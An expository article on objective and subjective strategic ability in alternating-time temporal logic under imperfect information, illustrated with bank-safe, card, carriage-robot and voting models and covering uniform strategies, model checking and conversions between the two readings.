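# Objective and Subjective Strategic Ability in Games with Imperfect Information

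## Games in which agents see only part of the state

Strategic ability under imperfect information, a subject on the border of logic and game theory, concerns what a player or group of players can bring about for certain in a game whose exact state they do not see. Examples of such players are card players who cannot see each other's hands and a coercer who tries to buy votes without access to the ballots. Computer scientists study the subject mainly for verification. They describe a system as a game, express as a formula the ability they want someone in it to have or lack, and use an algorithm to check whether the formula is true.

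A claim about strategic ability usually has the form "this coalition can achieve this goal", which has two main readings when information is imperfect. On the objective reading, the coalition has a strategy that its members can execute and that wins from the actual state of the game. On the subjective reading, the coalition needs a single such strategy that wins from every state its members cannot tell apart from the actual one, so that they know how to play. Both readings use the same model of a game, the same notion of an executable strategy and the same language for goals.

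### The model

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), set out the model on which most of this literature builds, the concurrent game structure. It consists of:

- a finite set of agents;
- a set of states, each labelled with the basic facts that hold in it, such as "the safe is open";
- for each agent and each state, a nonempty set of actions available to that agent there;
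- a transition function, which takes a state and one available action per agent and returns exactly one next state.

In every round, all agents choose their actions simultaneously, and the combination of actions determines the next state. The model has no randomness, so a modeller who needs chance adds an extra agent, often called the "environment", which deals the cards or loses the messages. The model has no payoffs either, although Jamroga (2015), in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, shows how to represent them as labels on states ("player 1 receives 3 here").

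In *Comparing Variants of Strategic Ability*, Bulling and Jamroga follow the usual practice of adding one relation per agent to represent what that agent cannot see. The relation q ∼a q′ means that agent a cannot tell state q from state q′. It is an equivalence, so it divides the states into blocks, called information sets in game theory, whose members all look the same to a. An agent must have the same actions available in indistinguishable states, since otherwise it could use the available actions to tell them apart. The result is a concurrent game structure with imperfect information. Full information is the special case in which every block contains a single state.

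A simple example is a game about a bank safe, which Jamroga and Ågotnes adapted in *Constructive Knowledge* from Schobbens's *Alternating-time logic with imperfect recall* (2004). A banker sets the code of the safe to 0 or 1 and leaves. A robber, who did not see the code, then types one digit. The right digit opens the safe, and the wrong one shuts the vault door and locks the robber inside.

| State | Situation | Banker's actions | Robber's actions | What follows |
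|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | no code yet | set0, set1 | wait | set0 leads to q1, set1 to q2 |
| q1 | the code is 0 | wait | type0, type1 | type0 leads to *open*, type1 to *jail* |
| q2 | the code is 1 | wait | type0, type1 | type1 leads to *open*, type0 to *jail* |
| *open* | the safe is open | wait | wait | the game stays here |
| *jail* | the robber is locked in | wait | wait | the game stays here |

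The banker can tell all five states apart. The robber can tell apart all of them except q1 and q2.

### Strategies that an agent can execute

A strategy specifies what an agent will do in every situation that might arise. Researchers use two kinds. A memoryless strategy is a function from states to available actions, so the agent's choice depends only on the current state. A perfect-recall strategy is a function from histories to available actions, where a history is the finite sequence of states from the start of play to the current state. A joint strategy for a coalition is a list of individual strategies, one per member.

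A robber who could see the full state could rob the bank by waiting in q0, typing 0 in q1 and typing 1 in q2, which amounts to typing whatever the code is. This strategy is a valid function from states to actions, but the robber in this game cannot follow it without already knowing the code. At the keypad the robber cannot tell q1 from q2, so any rule the robber can apply must give the same digit in both.

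A memoryless strategy s for agent a is uniform if q ∼a q′ implies s(q) = s(q′). The robber has four memoryless strategies, since there are two choices in q1, two in q2, and only waiting elsewhere. Two of them are uniform, "type 0 regardless" and "type 1 regardless". With a five-digit code, there are 100,000 states in which the robber might be standing at the keypad, and the robber cannot tell them apart. Only 100,000 strategies are then uniform, one for each number the robber might type, out of 100,000 to the power of 100,000 memoryless strategies.

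With perfect recall, the condition applies to histories instead of states. Two histories are indistinguishable to an agent if they have the same length and their states look alike to the agent at every step, and a uniform strategy prescribes the same action after both. Because indistinguishable histories have the same length, an agent with perfect recall can always tell how many rounds have passed. The histories q0, q1 and q0, q2 look alike to the robber at every step, so even with perfect recall the robber must type the same digit after either.

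In other games, whether an agent can achieve its goal depends on memory. In an example from Jamroga's textbook, a man at a shooting gallery knows that a rubber duck is in one of two cells, but not which one. He can shoot left, shoot right, or look into the cells and then return to his firing position. With perfect recall, he can look, remember where the duck is, and shoot at the correct cell. Without memory, his situation after looking appears the same to him as before, so if his plan is to look first, he will keep looking forever.

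Since Schobbens's paper, authors have marked these choices with two letters. A capital I stands for perfect information and a small i for imperfect information; a capital R stands for perfect recall and a small r for imperfect recall, meaning no memory beyond what the current state contains. An ir-strategy is a uniform memoryless strategy, and an iR-strategy is a uniform strategy with perfect recall. Ir- and IR-strategies are their perfect-information counterparts and need not be uniform.

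A joint strategy is uniform if each agent's part prescribes the same action in all states that the agent cannot tell apart. Under this definition, agents cannot pool what they see during play. Bulling and Jamroga illustrate uniformity with two robots that push a carriage from opposite sides around a loop of three positions, 0, 1 and 2. The carriage moves only when exactly one robot pushes. If robot 1 can see where the carriage is, it can keep the carriage away from position 1 on its own by waiting at 0 and pushing at 2. But if robot 1 sees only the colour of the floor, which is the same at 0 and 2, this strategy is not uniform because it requires different actions in two positions that look identical to robot 1.

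### Outcome paths and formulas

A strategy fixes only the behaviour of the agents who follow it, so it usually allows many courses of play. A path is an infinite sequence of states in which each state can follow from the one before. The outcome paths of a joint strategy s from state q, written out(q, s), are all the paths that start at q and on which the coalition follows s at every step, while the other agents take any available actions. If the robber always types 0, there are two outcome paths from q0. One goes through q1 and then stays in *open* forever, and the other goes through q2 and then stays in *jail*. The only outcome path from q1 leads to *open*.

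A coalition enforces a goal when the goal holds on every outcome path. This standard involves no probabilities, so a plan that fails for one code in 100,000 is as insufficient as one that fails for one code in two. It also places no uniformity condition on the outsiders, so the coalition's plan must work even if they happen, through luck or inside knowledge, to take the most damaging action at every turn.

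The language for stating such abilities is alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL. Its characteristic formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ means that coalition A can enforce γ, where γ describes a path by means of four temporal operators:

- X φ ("next"): φ holds in the next state;
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or in some later state;
- G φ ("always"): φ holds now and in every later state;
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or later, and φ holds in every state before that.

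Some authors write a circle, a diamond and a box for X, F and G. If r is the robber, ⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open means that the robber can ensure that the safe eventually opens. When everyone has full information, M, q ⊨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ holds for a model M and a state q if and only if A has a joint strategy s such that γ is true on every path in out(q, s). Variants of the logic change which strategies A may use and on which paths γ must be true.

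In plain ATL, exactly one temporal operator directly follows each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, as in ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ or ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ U ψ. Here φ and ψ are themselves formulas about states and may contain further ability operators, as in ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F⟨⟨B⟩⟩G φ. ATL* drops this restriction and allows any combination of temporal operators under a single ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. It can therefore express that the two robots can bring the carriage to position 1 and keep it there forever, ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩F G pos1, or that they can make it visit position 1 infinitely often, ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩G F pos1. Plain ATL cannot write either formula directly, because both place one temporal operator immediately inside another.

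The bank safe example shows two properties of these formulas that can mislead a newcomer. If only uniform strategies are allowed, ⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open is false at q0, since either digit may turn out wrong. But ⟨⟨b⟩⟩G ¬open, which says that the banker b can keep the safe shut, is also false there, because the robber may guess whichever code the banker sets. One side's inability to reach a goal therefore does not imply that the other side can prevent it. For the two together, ⟨⟨b, r⟩⟩F open is true, because "set 0, then type 0" is a uniform joint strategy with a single outcome path. "Set 1, then type 1" also works, but if the banker follows one of these plans and the robber follows the other, they fail. Bulling and Jamroga note that the definition ignores this problem and assumes that the members of a coalition somehow settle on one of their winning strategies.

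Model checking is the task of deciding whether a given formula holds in a given state of a given model. Some authors ask instead for all the states in which it holds. In both versions the game is fixed in advance, and the algorithm in effect solves it. Satisfiability, the related problem of deciding whether there is a game that makes a given formula true, is closer to designing a game than to solving one.

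### How uniformity entered the logic

Alur and colleagues first defined ATL for players who see the whole state, with strategies that are functions of the full sequence of states so far. The last technical section of the same paper treats turn-based games in which each player observes only some of the basic facts. Strategies there depend on the observed part of the history, so they are uniform by definition. The language is restricted so that each member of a coalition must be able to observe every fact that the coalition's goal mentions. Alur and colleagues say it "makes no sense" to require a player to reach a state where p holds when the player cannot observe p. This restriction excludes many properties one might want to verify, for instance that a courier can deliver a parcel even if the courier never learns whether it arrived.

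*Tractable Multiagent Planning for Epistemic Goals* (van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2002) keeps the ATL rule for strategies and adds operators for knowledge. The resulting logic is called alternating-time temporal epistemic logic, or ATEL. Its models contain the relations ∼a, and the formula K_a φ, "agent a knows that φ", is true in a state when φ is true in every state that a cannot tell from it. Other operators express what a group knows. In one of the paper's examples, if Bob knows the combination to a safe, then he is able to open the safe for as long as nobody changes the combination.

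The problem arises because ATEL still defines a strategy as any function from sequences of states to available choices. The relations ∼a determine what agents know but do not restrict their strategies. In the bank-safe model, "type whatever the code is" therefore counts as a strategy, and ⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open is true at q0. Adding a knowledge operator does not fix this. As Jamroga and Ågotnes point out, K_r ⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open is also true at q0, because the robber knows exactly which state the game is in before the banker acts. ATEL thus implies that the robber can open the safe and knows it. *Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time* (van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2003), the longer journal version, keeps the same definition.

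Jamroga (2003), in *Some Remarks on Alternating Temporal Epistemic Logic*, used a card game to diagnose the fault. The deck holds an ace, a king and a queen; the ace beats the king, the king beats the queen, and the queen beats the ace. Two players get one card each, then the first may keep that card or trade it for the one left over. In each of the six possible deals, exactly one of these moves wins. If the first player has the ace, they should keep it when the opponent has the king and trade it when the opponent has the queen, but they cannot see which card the opponent has. The same problem arises with the king and the queen, so any plan the first player can execute wins in three deals and loses in three. Yet the ATEL formula for "the first player can win" is true before the deal.

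Jamroga's remedy was to require one action per information set, as von Neumann and Morgenstern had done in *Theory of Games and Economic Behaviour*. ATEL's models could not express this rule because they identified an action with the set of states it might lead to. Trading the ace leads to different states depending on the opponent's card, so it could not be represented as the same action in both cases. Jamroga therefore gave actions names, as Alur and colleagues had done in the 2002 version of ATL, and required a strategy to choose the same name after indistinguishable histories.

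Several rival logics followed within a few years, and in 2007 Jamroga and Ågotnes reported that most, if not all, of them admitted only uniform strategies. That point has been settled since. The proposals disagreed about another problem, which uniformity does not resolve and which Jamroga had already encountered in 2003. With his repair, the card player could not force a win before the deal, but the formula for "can force a win" became true after it, whatever the cards.

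The bank safe example works the same way. Suppose that the banker has set the code to 0 and left for lunch, so that the game is in q1. The strategy "type 0 regardless" is uniform, the robber is physically capable of carrying it out, and its only outcome path from q1 leads to the open safe. In q2, "type 1 regardless" also opens the safe. The robber can work out that one of the two strategies must succeed, but cannot tell which. If success from the actual state is enough, the robber gains the ability to open the safe just by waiting for the banker to leave. If "type 0 regardless" must also succeed from q2, which the robber cannot rule out, it fails. A definition of ability therefore has to specify both which strategies an agent can execute and the states from which the chosen strategy must win.

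## Testing a strategy under the two readings

### The two truth conditions

Both readings ask for a uniform strategy, and both require the goal to hold on every outcome path. They differ in where those paths start. Take a model M, a state q, a coalition A and a goal γ that contains no further ability operators. The conditions are:

- Objective ability: M, q ⊨obj ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ if and only if there is a uniform strategy s for A such that, for every path λ in out(q, s), γ is true on λ.
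- Subjective ability: M, q ⊨subj ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ if and only if there is a uniform strategy s for A such that, for every state q′ with q ∼A q′ and every path λ in out(q′, s), γ is true on λ.

Under the objective reading, the strategy must win from the actual state. The subjective reading also requires it to win from every state indistinguishable from that one.

For a single agent a, the relation ∼A is ∼a. For a coalition A, Bulling and Jamroga follow Schobbens: q ∼A q′ holds if at least one member cannot tell q and q′ apart. This is the most common convention, and the examples below use it.

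In *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities*, Belardinelli, Condurache and colleagues (2022) define the two readings so that they differ only in the set of paths. The objective outcomes of s at q are the paths in out(q, s). The subjective outcomes are the union of the sets out(q′, s) for all look-alikes q′ of q. Both readings require uniform strategies. What an agent cannot see therefore limits its strategies on both readings, but adds starting states only on the subjective one.

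The subjective test adds paths only from states that the agent cannot distinguish from the starting state. If play later reaches a state that the agent confuses with another, the test does not add paths from that other state. Uniformity already ensures that the agent would act the same way in both.

Both definitions are still in use. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) calls them "equally relevant in the literature" and extends both to games with chance in a single framework.

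### The test as a procedure

To test a claim that coalition A can achieve γ from state q:

1. Fix a uniform strategy s for A.
2. List the starting states. For the objective reading, this is q alone. For the subjective reading, it is q together with all its look-alikes.
3. From each starting state, check that γ holds on every outcome path of s.

If s passes, the coalition has the ability. A positive answer can include the strategy, so that anyone can check that it is uniform and wins from the listed states. If s fails, another uniform strategy may still win, so a negative answer needs an argument that covers all uniform strategies.

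Step 3 can be carried out for a memoryless strategy in a finite model, even though the outcome paths are infinite and there may be infinitely many of them. The usual algorithm, as *I Would If I Could* (2026) describes it, deletes every transition in which a member of A does something other than what s prescribes. The remaining paths are exactly the outcome paths. Since the coalition has no choices left to make, a standard algorithm for temporal logic can then check whether all paths in the remaining graph satisfy γ.

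For simple goals and small models, one can do this by hand:

- For X p, check that p holds in every state that can come directly after a starting state.
- For G p, collect all the states that can be reached from the starting states, including the starting states themselves, and check that p holds in each.
- For F p, look for a way to go on forever without meeting p. In a finite graph, this means looking for a loop of states without p that play can enter before p has ever held.

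### The safe after the code is set

In the bank-safe game at q1, the code is 0, but the robber cannot tell q1 from q2 and so thinks it may be 1. The goal is F open, and the table gives the outcomes of the robber's two uniform strategies.

| Strategy | From q1 (code 0) | From q2 (code 1) |
|---|---|---|
| type 0 regardless | *open* | *jail* |
| type 1 regardless | *jail* | *open* |

Objective ability at q1 depends only on the q1 column. That column contains a success, for "type 0 regardless", so the robber has objective ability to open the safe. Subjective ability requires a row in which both entries are successes. No row meets this requirement, so the robber lacks subjective ability.

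Each column of the table contains a success, so an executable winning strategy exists in both states that the robber considers possible. He therefore knows that a winning strategy exists, but there is no strategy that he knows will win.

A five-digit code would only make the table larger. Every column would still contain a success, so the robber would still have objective ability and know that a winning strategy exists, but every row would contain 99,999 failures.

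### Knowing that a strategy wins and knowing which one

The gap between "each column contains a success" and "some row contains only successes" is one of quantifier order:

- The agent knows that a winning strategy exists if, for every look-alike q′, there is a uniform strategy s that wins from q′.
- The agent knows which strategy wins if there is a uniform strategy s such that, for every look-alike q′, s wins from q′.

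The strategy may change from one look-alike state to the next when "for every q′" comes before "there is s", but must stay the same when the order is reversed. Philosophers call the first, weaker kind of knowledge *de dicto* and the second, stronger kind *de re*. In *Knowing How to Play*, Herzig and Troquard (2006) write the first as K∃x p(x), knowing that something has property p, and the second as ∃x K p(x), knowing of a particular thing that it has p.

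Their example is a blind agent next to a light switch. The agent does not know whether the lamp is on, can toggle the switch or do nothing, and wants the lamp to be on in the next state. Toggling works if the lamp is off, and doing nothing works if it is on. So the agent knows that one of the two actions will succeed, but not which.

Herzig and Troquard attribute the problem with this example in the older logic ATEL to non-uniform strategies. But banning such strategies does not remove the problem, because "toggle regardless" and "do nothing regardless" are both uniform, and one of them works whatever the state of the lamp. Jamroga and Ågotnes point out more generally that uniformity does not affect whether an agent can enforce something in the next state. Only the action in the current state matters, and an agent can always extend a single action to a uniform strategy by taking the same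 action in every state it cannot distinguish from the current one. The order of the quantifiers has to change, as it does in Herzig and Troquard's own solution, where an agent knows how to bring about φ if there is an action that the agent knows leads to φ.

They also consider a version in which the agent can touch the bulb to find out whether the lamp is on. The agent can then touch the bulb first and toggle the switch only if the lamp is off. This uniform plan works from both starting states, so the agent now knows how to get the light on, though one step later. An agent can thus have subjective ability without knowing which state it starts in, provided it can learn enough along the way.

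For one-step goals, the two readings also differ in how hard ability is to check. According to *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026), if a model has a compact description and strategies are memoryless, checking objective one-step ability is in the same complexity class, PSPACE, as with perfect information. Checking subjective one-step ability is complete for a larger class, P^NEXP.

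Jamroga and Ågotnes distinguish four levels of ability. The table lists them from weakest to strongest and gives, for each, a situation in which an agent reaches that level but none above it.

| Level | Condition at state q | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Some behaviour wins | some strategy, uniform or not, wins from q | the robber before the banker sets the code |
| An executable strategy wins (objective ability) | some uniform strategy wins from q | an election official who does not know who is ahead |
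| The agent knows that one exists (*de dicto*) | for every look-alike q′, some uniform strategy wins from q′ | the robber after the banker has set the code |
| The agent knows which one wins (*de re*, subjective ability) | one uniform strategy wins from every look-alike q′ | a robber who saw the banker set the code |

The election official comes from a small voting model by Belardinelli and colleagues. A voter votes for one of two candidates and may then send a signal, over a separate channel, that flips the vote to the other candidate. The official sees neither choice and then either publishes the result or blocks it. Suppose the vote now counts for candidate 1. "Publish regardless" is a uniform strategy that makes candidate 1 win, so the official has objective ability. But four states look the same to the official at this point, and in some of them the vote counts for candidate 2 and the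 official cannot make candidate 1 win. Unlike the robber at the keypad, the official therefore does not know that a winning strategy exists.

Each level implies all the weaker ones. If one strategy wins from every look-alike, then every look-alike has a winning strategy. If every look-alike has a winning strategy, so does the actual state, because it is one of its own look-alikes. And if a uniform strategy wins, then some strategy wins. The examples show that none of these implications can be reversed. For instance, before the banker sets the code, the strategy "type whatever the code turns out to be" wins, but each of the two uniform strategies can end in jail.

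### Two robots and a carriage

In the safe and lamp examples, nobody interferes once the agent has to act. The carriage game of Bulling and Jamroga is a better exercise for the full test, because each robot has to reckon with the other. The carriage moves only when exactly one robot pushes, and its direction depends on which one:

- If only robot 1 pushes, the carriage moves from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, or from 2 to 0.
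- If only robot 2 pushes, it moves the opposite way, from 0 to 2, from 2 to 1, or from 1 to 0.

Robot 1 sees only the colour of the floor and cannot tell positions 0 and 2 apart. Robot 2 sees only the floor's texture, which is the same at positions 0 and 1.

Can robot 1 alone ensure that the carriage never reaches position 2 if it starts at position 0 (G ¬pos2)? A uniform memoryless strategy for robot 1 assigns one action to both positions 0 and 2 and one action to position 1, which gives four strategies.

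| Action at 0 and 2 | Action at 1 | From position 0 | From position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| push | push | fails: if robot 2 keeps waiting, the carriage goes to 1 and then to 2 | fails at once |
| push | wait | succeeds | fails at once |
| wait | push | fails: if robot 2 pushes, the carriage goes to 2 | fails at once |
| wait | wait | fails: if robot 2 pushes, the carriage goes to 2 | fails at once |

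The successful strategy blocks both ways into position 2. At position 0, robot 1 pushes, so the carriage moves to 1 if robot 2 waits and stays at 0 if robot 2 pushes. At position 1, robot 1 waits, so the carriage stays at 1 if robot 2 waits and goes back to 0 if robot 2 pushes. The carriage can therefore reach only positions 0 and 1, whatever robot 2 does.

Robot 1 therefore has objective ability to avoid position 2. Subjective ability would also require the same strategy to succeed from position 2, because robot 1 cannot rule out that the carriage started there. Every strategy fails from that position, since a carriage that starts there has already broken the rule. So robot 1 does not know which strategy wins, or even that one exists. Its situation is like the election official's. Perfect recall would not help, because remembering later events cannot change where the carriage started.

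Robot 1 lacks even objective ability to keep the carriage away from position 1. If it pushes at positions 0 and 2, the carriage moves from 0 to 1 when robot 2 waits. If it waits at both, robot 2 can push the carriage from 0 to 2 and then to 1. Bulling and Jamroga's formula for this result covers both robots, but it is correct only for robot 1. Robot 2 can recognise position 2, so it can push at 0 and 1 and wait at 2. The carriage then moves only between 0 and 2, so robot 2 has objective ability to keep it away from position 1. This strategy mirrors robot 1's strategy for avoiding position 2.

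When the robots work together, the subjective test covers more starting states. If the carriage is at position 0, robot 1 can't rule out position 2, and robot 2 can't rule out position 1. Under the usual convention, the coalition's strategy must then succeed from all three positions.

Both robots can wait forever to keep the carriage away from position 1. From position 0, this strategy has a single outcome path, on which the carriage never moves, so the robots have objective ability. They lack subjective ability because robot 2 cannot rule out that the carriage is already at position 1.

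The robots can bring the carriage to position 1 if robot 1 always pushes and robot 2 always waits. The carriage arrives after one step from position 0 and after two steps from position 2, and it is already there if it starts in position 1. Because the strategy succeeds from all three positions, the robots know how to get the carriage to position 1 even though neither knows where it is. They therefore have subjective ability, and with it objective ability.

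The robots can also keep the carriage at position 1. Robot 2 always waits, and robot 1 pushes at positions 0 and 2 and waits at position 1. This joint strategy is memoryless and uniform, and it brings the carriage to position 1 from every starting position and leaves it there. Bulling and Jamroga write that the robots need memory for this goal, F G pos1, but they overlook that robot 1 can recognise position 1 by its colour. The mistake is easy to make, because showing that no such strategy exists means ruling out all sixteen joint strategies, since each robot has four.

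### Why "always" goals fail so easily

Two cooperating robots know how to reach position 1 but not how to stay away from it, even though staying away takes no effort. This is because G ("always") includes the present moment, so G p is false on any path that starts in a state without p, whatever anyone does afterwards. If even one look-alike of the actual state violates p, every strategy fails the subjective test for G p.

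The formula φ U φ isolates this effect. If φ is true now, the formula is satisfied immediately. If φ is false now, the formula cannot be satisfied later, because φ would have to hold at every earlier moment, including the present. So φ U φ just means "φ holds now", and no strategy can affect it. On the objective reading, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ U φ is therefore equivalent to φ. On the subjective reading, it means that φ holds in all states that a cannot tell from the actual one, which is the definition of "a knows that φ". Belardinelli and colleagues use this to define knowledge in terms of subjective ability. They point out that no such definition is available on the objective reading, where only the actual starting state matters.

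An agent therefore has the subjective ability to enforce G p only if it knows that p is true at the start. For a coalition, under the usual convention, every member must know this. At position 0, robot 2 does not know that the carriage is away from position 1, so no coalition that includes robot 2 has the subjective ability to keep the carriage away from position 1.

"Eventually" goals behave in the opposite way. F p includes the present, so any strategy succeeds from a look-alike in which p already holds. In the subjective test for reaching position 1, every strategy therefore succeeds when the starting position is 1. For X p, it doesn't matter whether p holds at the start.

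A subjective "always" claim can therefore be false either because the agents lack a good strategy or merely because they cannot rule out a bad start. One way to find out which is to test the goal from the next state onwards, X G p, which ATL* can express. For the two robots and position 1, this changes the answer. Suppose robot 2 always waits, and robot 1 pushes at position 1 and waits elsewhere. From positions 0 and 2, the carriage stays where it is. From position 1, it moves to position 2 and stays there. This one strategy works from all three starting positions, so the robots know how to keep the carriage away from position 1 from the next step on, and ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩X G ¬pos1 is true subjectively.

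The answer is still negative for robot 1 alone and position 2. If the carriage starts at position 2, robot 2 can hold it there by pushing whenever robot 1 pushes and waiting whenever robot 1 waits. Robot 1 therefore has no sure way of leaving position 2, in addition to the problem of starting there.

### When one answer settles the other

For goals that contain no further ability operators, subjective ability implies objective ability. Suppose a uniform strategy s passes the subjective test at q. That test includes q as a starting state, because every state is indistinguishable from itself. So γ holds on every path in out(q, s), and s also passes the objective test.

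A strategy that passes the subjective test also passes the objective one, so a verifier that finds such a strategy has established both kinds of ability. If no strategy passes the objective test, the verifier can skip the subjective one. For example, neither robot can bring the carriage from position 0 to position 1 on its own, because the other can keep the carriage still by copying its every action. Neither robot therefore has the objective or the subjective ability to do so.

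The proof needs a convention for the empty coalition, where ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩γ means that γ will happen whatever the agents do. If look-alikes are the states that at least one member confuses with q, then the empty coalition has none, so even q is not a starting state. Every goal would then pass the subjective test, because there would be no paths to check. Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski (2016), in *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information*, stipulate that for the empty coalition each state looks only like itself. The implication then holds for all coalitions.

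Jamroga and colleagues also state that the two readings coincide when no member of the coalition confuses q with any other state and γ contains no nested ability operators. Both tests then start from the same states. In the voting model, the official has no uncertainty about the state before the voter acts, and Belardinelli and colleagues find the same answers on both readings. The voter cannot make either candidate win, since the official may block the result, but can prevent either one from winning by voting for the other. Voter and official together can get either candidate elected. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. At position 0, both robots are unsure where the carriage is, yet on both readings they can together bring it to position 1.

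The restriction on nested operators matters because an ability inside the goal is evaluated in later states, which a player may be unable to tell apart from others even if he can identify the starting state. At q0, for example, the robber knows which state the game is in. The formula ⟨⟨r⟩⟩X⟨⟨r⟩⟩X open means that he can ensure that in the next state he will be able to open the safe in one step. It is true at q0 on the objective reading, because he only has to wait for the banker to set the code, but false on the subjective reading, because in q1 and q2 he does not know which digit to type.

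When the goal contains a negation, the implication from subjective to objective ability can also fail. The formula ⟨⟨r⟩⟩X ¬⟨⟨r⟩⟩X open means that the robber can ensure that in the next state he will not be able to open the safe in one step. It is true at q0 on the subjective reading and false on the objective one. Subjective ability is harder to have, so statements that deny it are true more often. In a formula with several ability operators, the implication is therefore guaranteed only for an innermost operator, whose goal mentions no other ability. Bulling and Jamroga prove a related result about general laws, which are formulas that are true in every state of every model. They show that each reading has laws that fail on the other.

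## Choosing the reading and setting the starting states

### Who picks the strategy

Objective and subjective ability differ only in the starting states from which a strategy must win. The choice between them depends mainly on who picks the strategy and how much that person knows about the starting state.

Bulling and Jamroga give two examples of agents that can have objective ability without subjective ability: a garbage-collecting robot that runs its producer's program, and a Master's student who follows a supervisor's hint. The robot does not have to find the program or know that it works, because the producer has taken care of both.

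Objective ability is the right notion for a machine when whoever wrote its program knew the starting state, so how well the robot example works depends on what the producer knows. If the robot always starts from the same spot in the same building, its program only has to win from that one state. If the producer sells the robot to a thousand households, the program has to win from every starting state the producer cannot rule out, even though the producer is not a player in the game.

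Agents who must find their own plan need subjective ability. Jamroga and colleagues chose the subjective reading partly because they consider it more standard in ATL and partly because it is more relevant to solving games. They point out that a poker or bridge player needs one strategy that works whatever cards the opponents hold. Objective ability in bridge would mean only that some line of play wins against the actual deal, and the player could not identify it without seeing all four hands.

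The choice of reading sometimes makes no difference, which is worth checking before arguing about which reading is right. In *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret*, Tabatabaei and Jamroga (2023) use the subjective reading, which they treat as the classical one, to express that a voter can vote either way without a coercer ever learning which. In their smallest model, both readings give the same answer because the voter sees the whole state.

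Maubert, Murano and colleagues (2020) let the modeller choose the reading by specifying a set of initial situations, from all of which a team's strategy must win. A set containing only the actual situation gives objective ability. Adding every situation that some team member cannot distinguish from the actual one gives subjective ability. The modeller can also handle the case of the robot's producer by using the set of situations that the producer cannot rule out.

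### What each answer proves

| Answer | Objective reading | Subjective reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Some executable strategy wins from the actual start. The coalition may need luck or advice to pick it. | One executable strategy wins from every start the coalition considers possible. The coalition can find it by studying the model. |
| No | No executable strategy wins from the actual start, so advice about the start would not help. | No single strategy covers every start the coalition considers possible. The coalition may still win with luck or advice. |

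For goals without nested abilities, subjective ability implies objective ability. The stronger result to aim for is therefore a subjective "yes" when the claim affirms an ability and an objective "no" when it denies one.

Suppose a bank claims that a robber cannot open its safe. A subjective "no" at q1, where the code is 0, means that the robber cannot work out a reliable plan from what he sees. He might still have one if a bribed clerk told him which digit to type. An objective "no" would rule this out, because it means that every plan he can execute may fail even from the actual state. It would still not cover an accomplice who keeps sending messages during play, so the modeller has to represent such an accomplice explicitly, for instance as another member of the coalition.

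When security rests on a secret, an objective "no" may be impossible to get. At q1 the objective answer is "yes" however long the code is, so a verifier who required an objective "no" from that state would have to reject every password. The verifier can instead start from q0, where the banker has not yet chosen a code. A clerk has nothing to reveal at that point, and the answer is "no" on both readings.

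*Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* adds a probability threshold to both readings and allows strategies that choose actions at random. This makes it possible to measure how likely the attacker is to succeed, which neither kind of "no" does. For the safe, it shows how much keeping the code secret lowers the chance of success that the robber can guarantee. If the robber at the keypad types 0 with probability p, the safe opens with probability p from q1 and 1 − p from q2. On the objective reading at q1, he can set p = 1, and the safe is certain to open. On the subjective reading, he can guarantee only the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is at most one half. With a five-digit code, the most he can guarantee is 1 in 100,000.

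For a promise that a user can do something, the subjective "yes" is the stronger result. Belardinelli and colleagues describe resistance to coercion as a promise that, whatever the coercer does, the voter has a strategy to vote as intended while appearing to comply. If such a strategy exists but the voter cannot tell which one it is, the promise is of little use. A subjective "yes" for a single user also holds in every state the user cannot distinguish from q, because the test has the same starting states in each of them, whereas an objective "yes" applies only to q.

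Conversely, the most convincing evidence that a system is vulnerable is a subjective "yes" for the attacker, since the attack then needs no inside help. An objective "no" for the users is the most convincing evidence that a design fails them, since even good instructions would not help.

### Getting one answer from a checker built for the other

Many programs and algorithms support only one reading. For a goal without nested abilities, one extra state is enough to get the other answer.

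To test whether coalition A has subjective ability to achieve γ at q with a checker that supports only the objective reading, we can add a fresh state q*. At q*, members of A can only wait, while an agent outside A chooses the next state from among q and its look-alikes. Every agent must be able to tell q* apart from all other states. If everyone in the model belongs to A, we can add a dummy agent who makes this one choice and does nothing afterwards.

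Every outcome path from q* now consists of q* followed by an outcome path from q or one of its look-alikes, and all such paths can occur:

out(q*, s) = { q*λ : λ ∈ out(q′, s) for some q′ with q ∼A q′ }

The coalition has no real choice in q*, so its uniform strategies in the new model M* correspond to its uniform strategies in M. It follows that:

M*, q* ⊨obj ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X γ if and only if M, q ⊨subj ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ

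The bank-safe game already contains such a state. The robber recognises q0 and can only wait there, while the banker, an outsider, moves the game to q1 or q2. Saying that the robber objectively cannot open the safe from q0 is therefore the same as saying that he subjectively cannot open it from q1.

The opposite conversion uses a fresh, recognisable state q° whose only successor is q. The subjective test at q° has a single starting state, because the coalition confuses q° with nothing. The outcome paths are those from q with q° in front, so, writing M° for the enlarged model:

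M°, q° ⊨subj ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X γ if and only if M, q ⊨obj ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ

If q° leads only to q1, a robber who starts in q° knows that the code will be 0, so he knows in advance that "type 0 regardless" will open the safe. In effect, starting in q° gives the coalition the information about the start that the objective reading takes for granted.

Published descriptions differ on what each conversion does. Maubert, Pinchinat and Bozzelli (2013), in *The Complexity of Synthesizing Uniform Strategies*, add a fresh start from which the opponent can move to any position the player cannot distinguish from the original start. They state that winning from the original start is objective ability and winning from the fresh start is subjective ability, which agrees with the derivation above. Jamroga and colleagues describe a fresh start with the same successors, but present it as a way to reduce checking objective ability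 to checking subjective ability.

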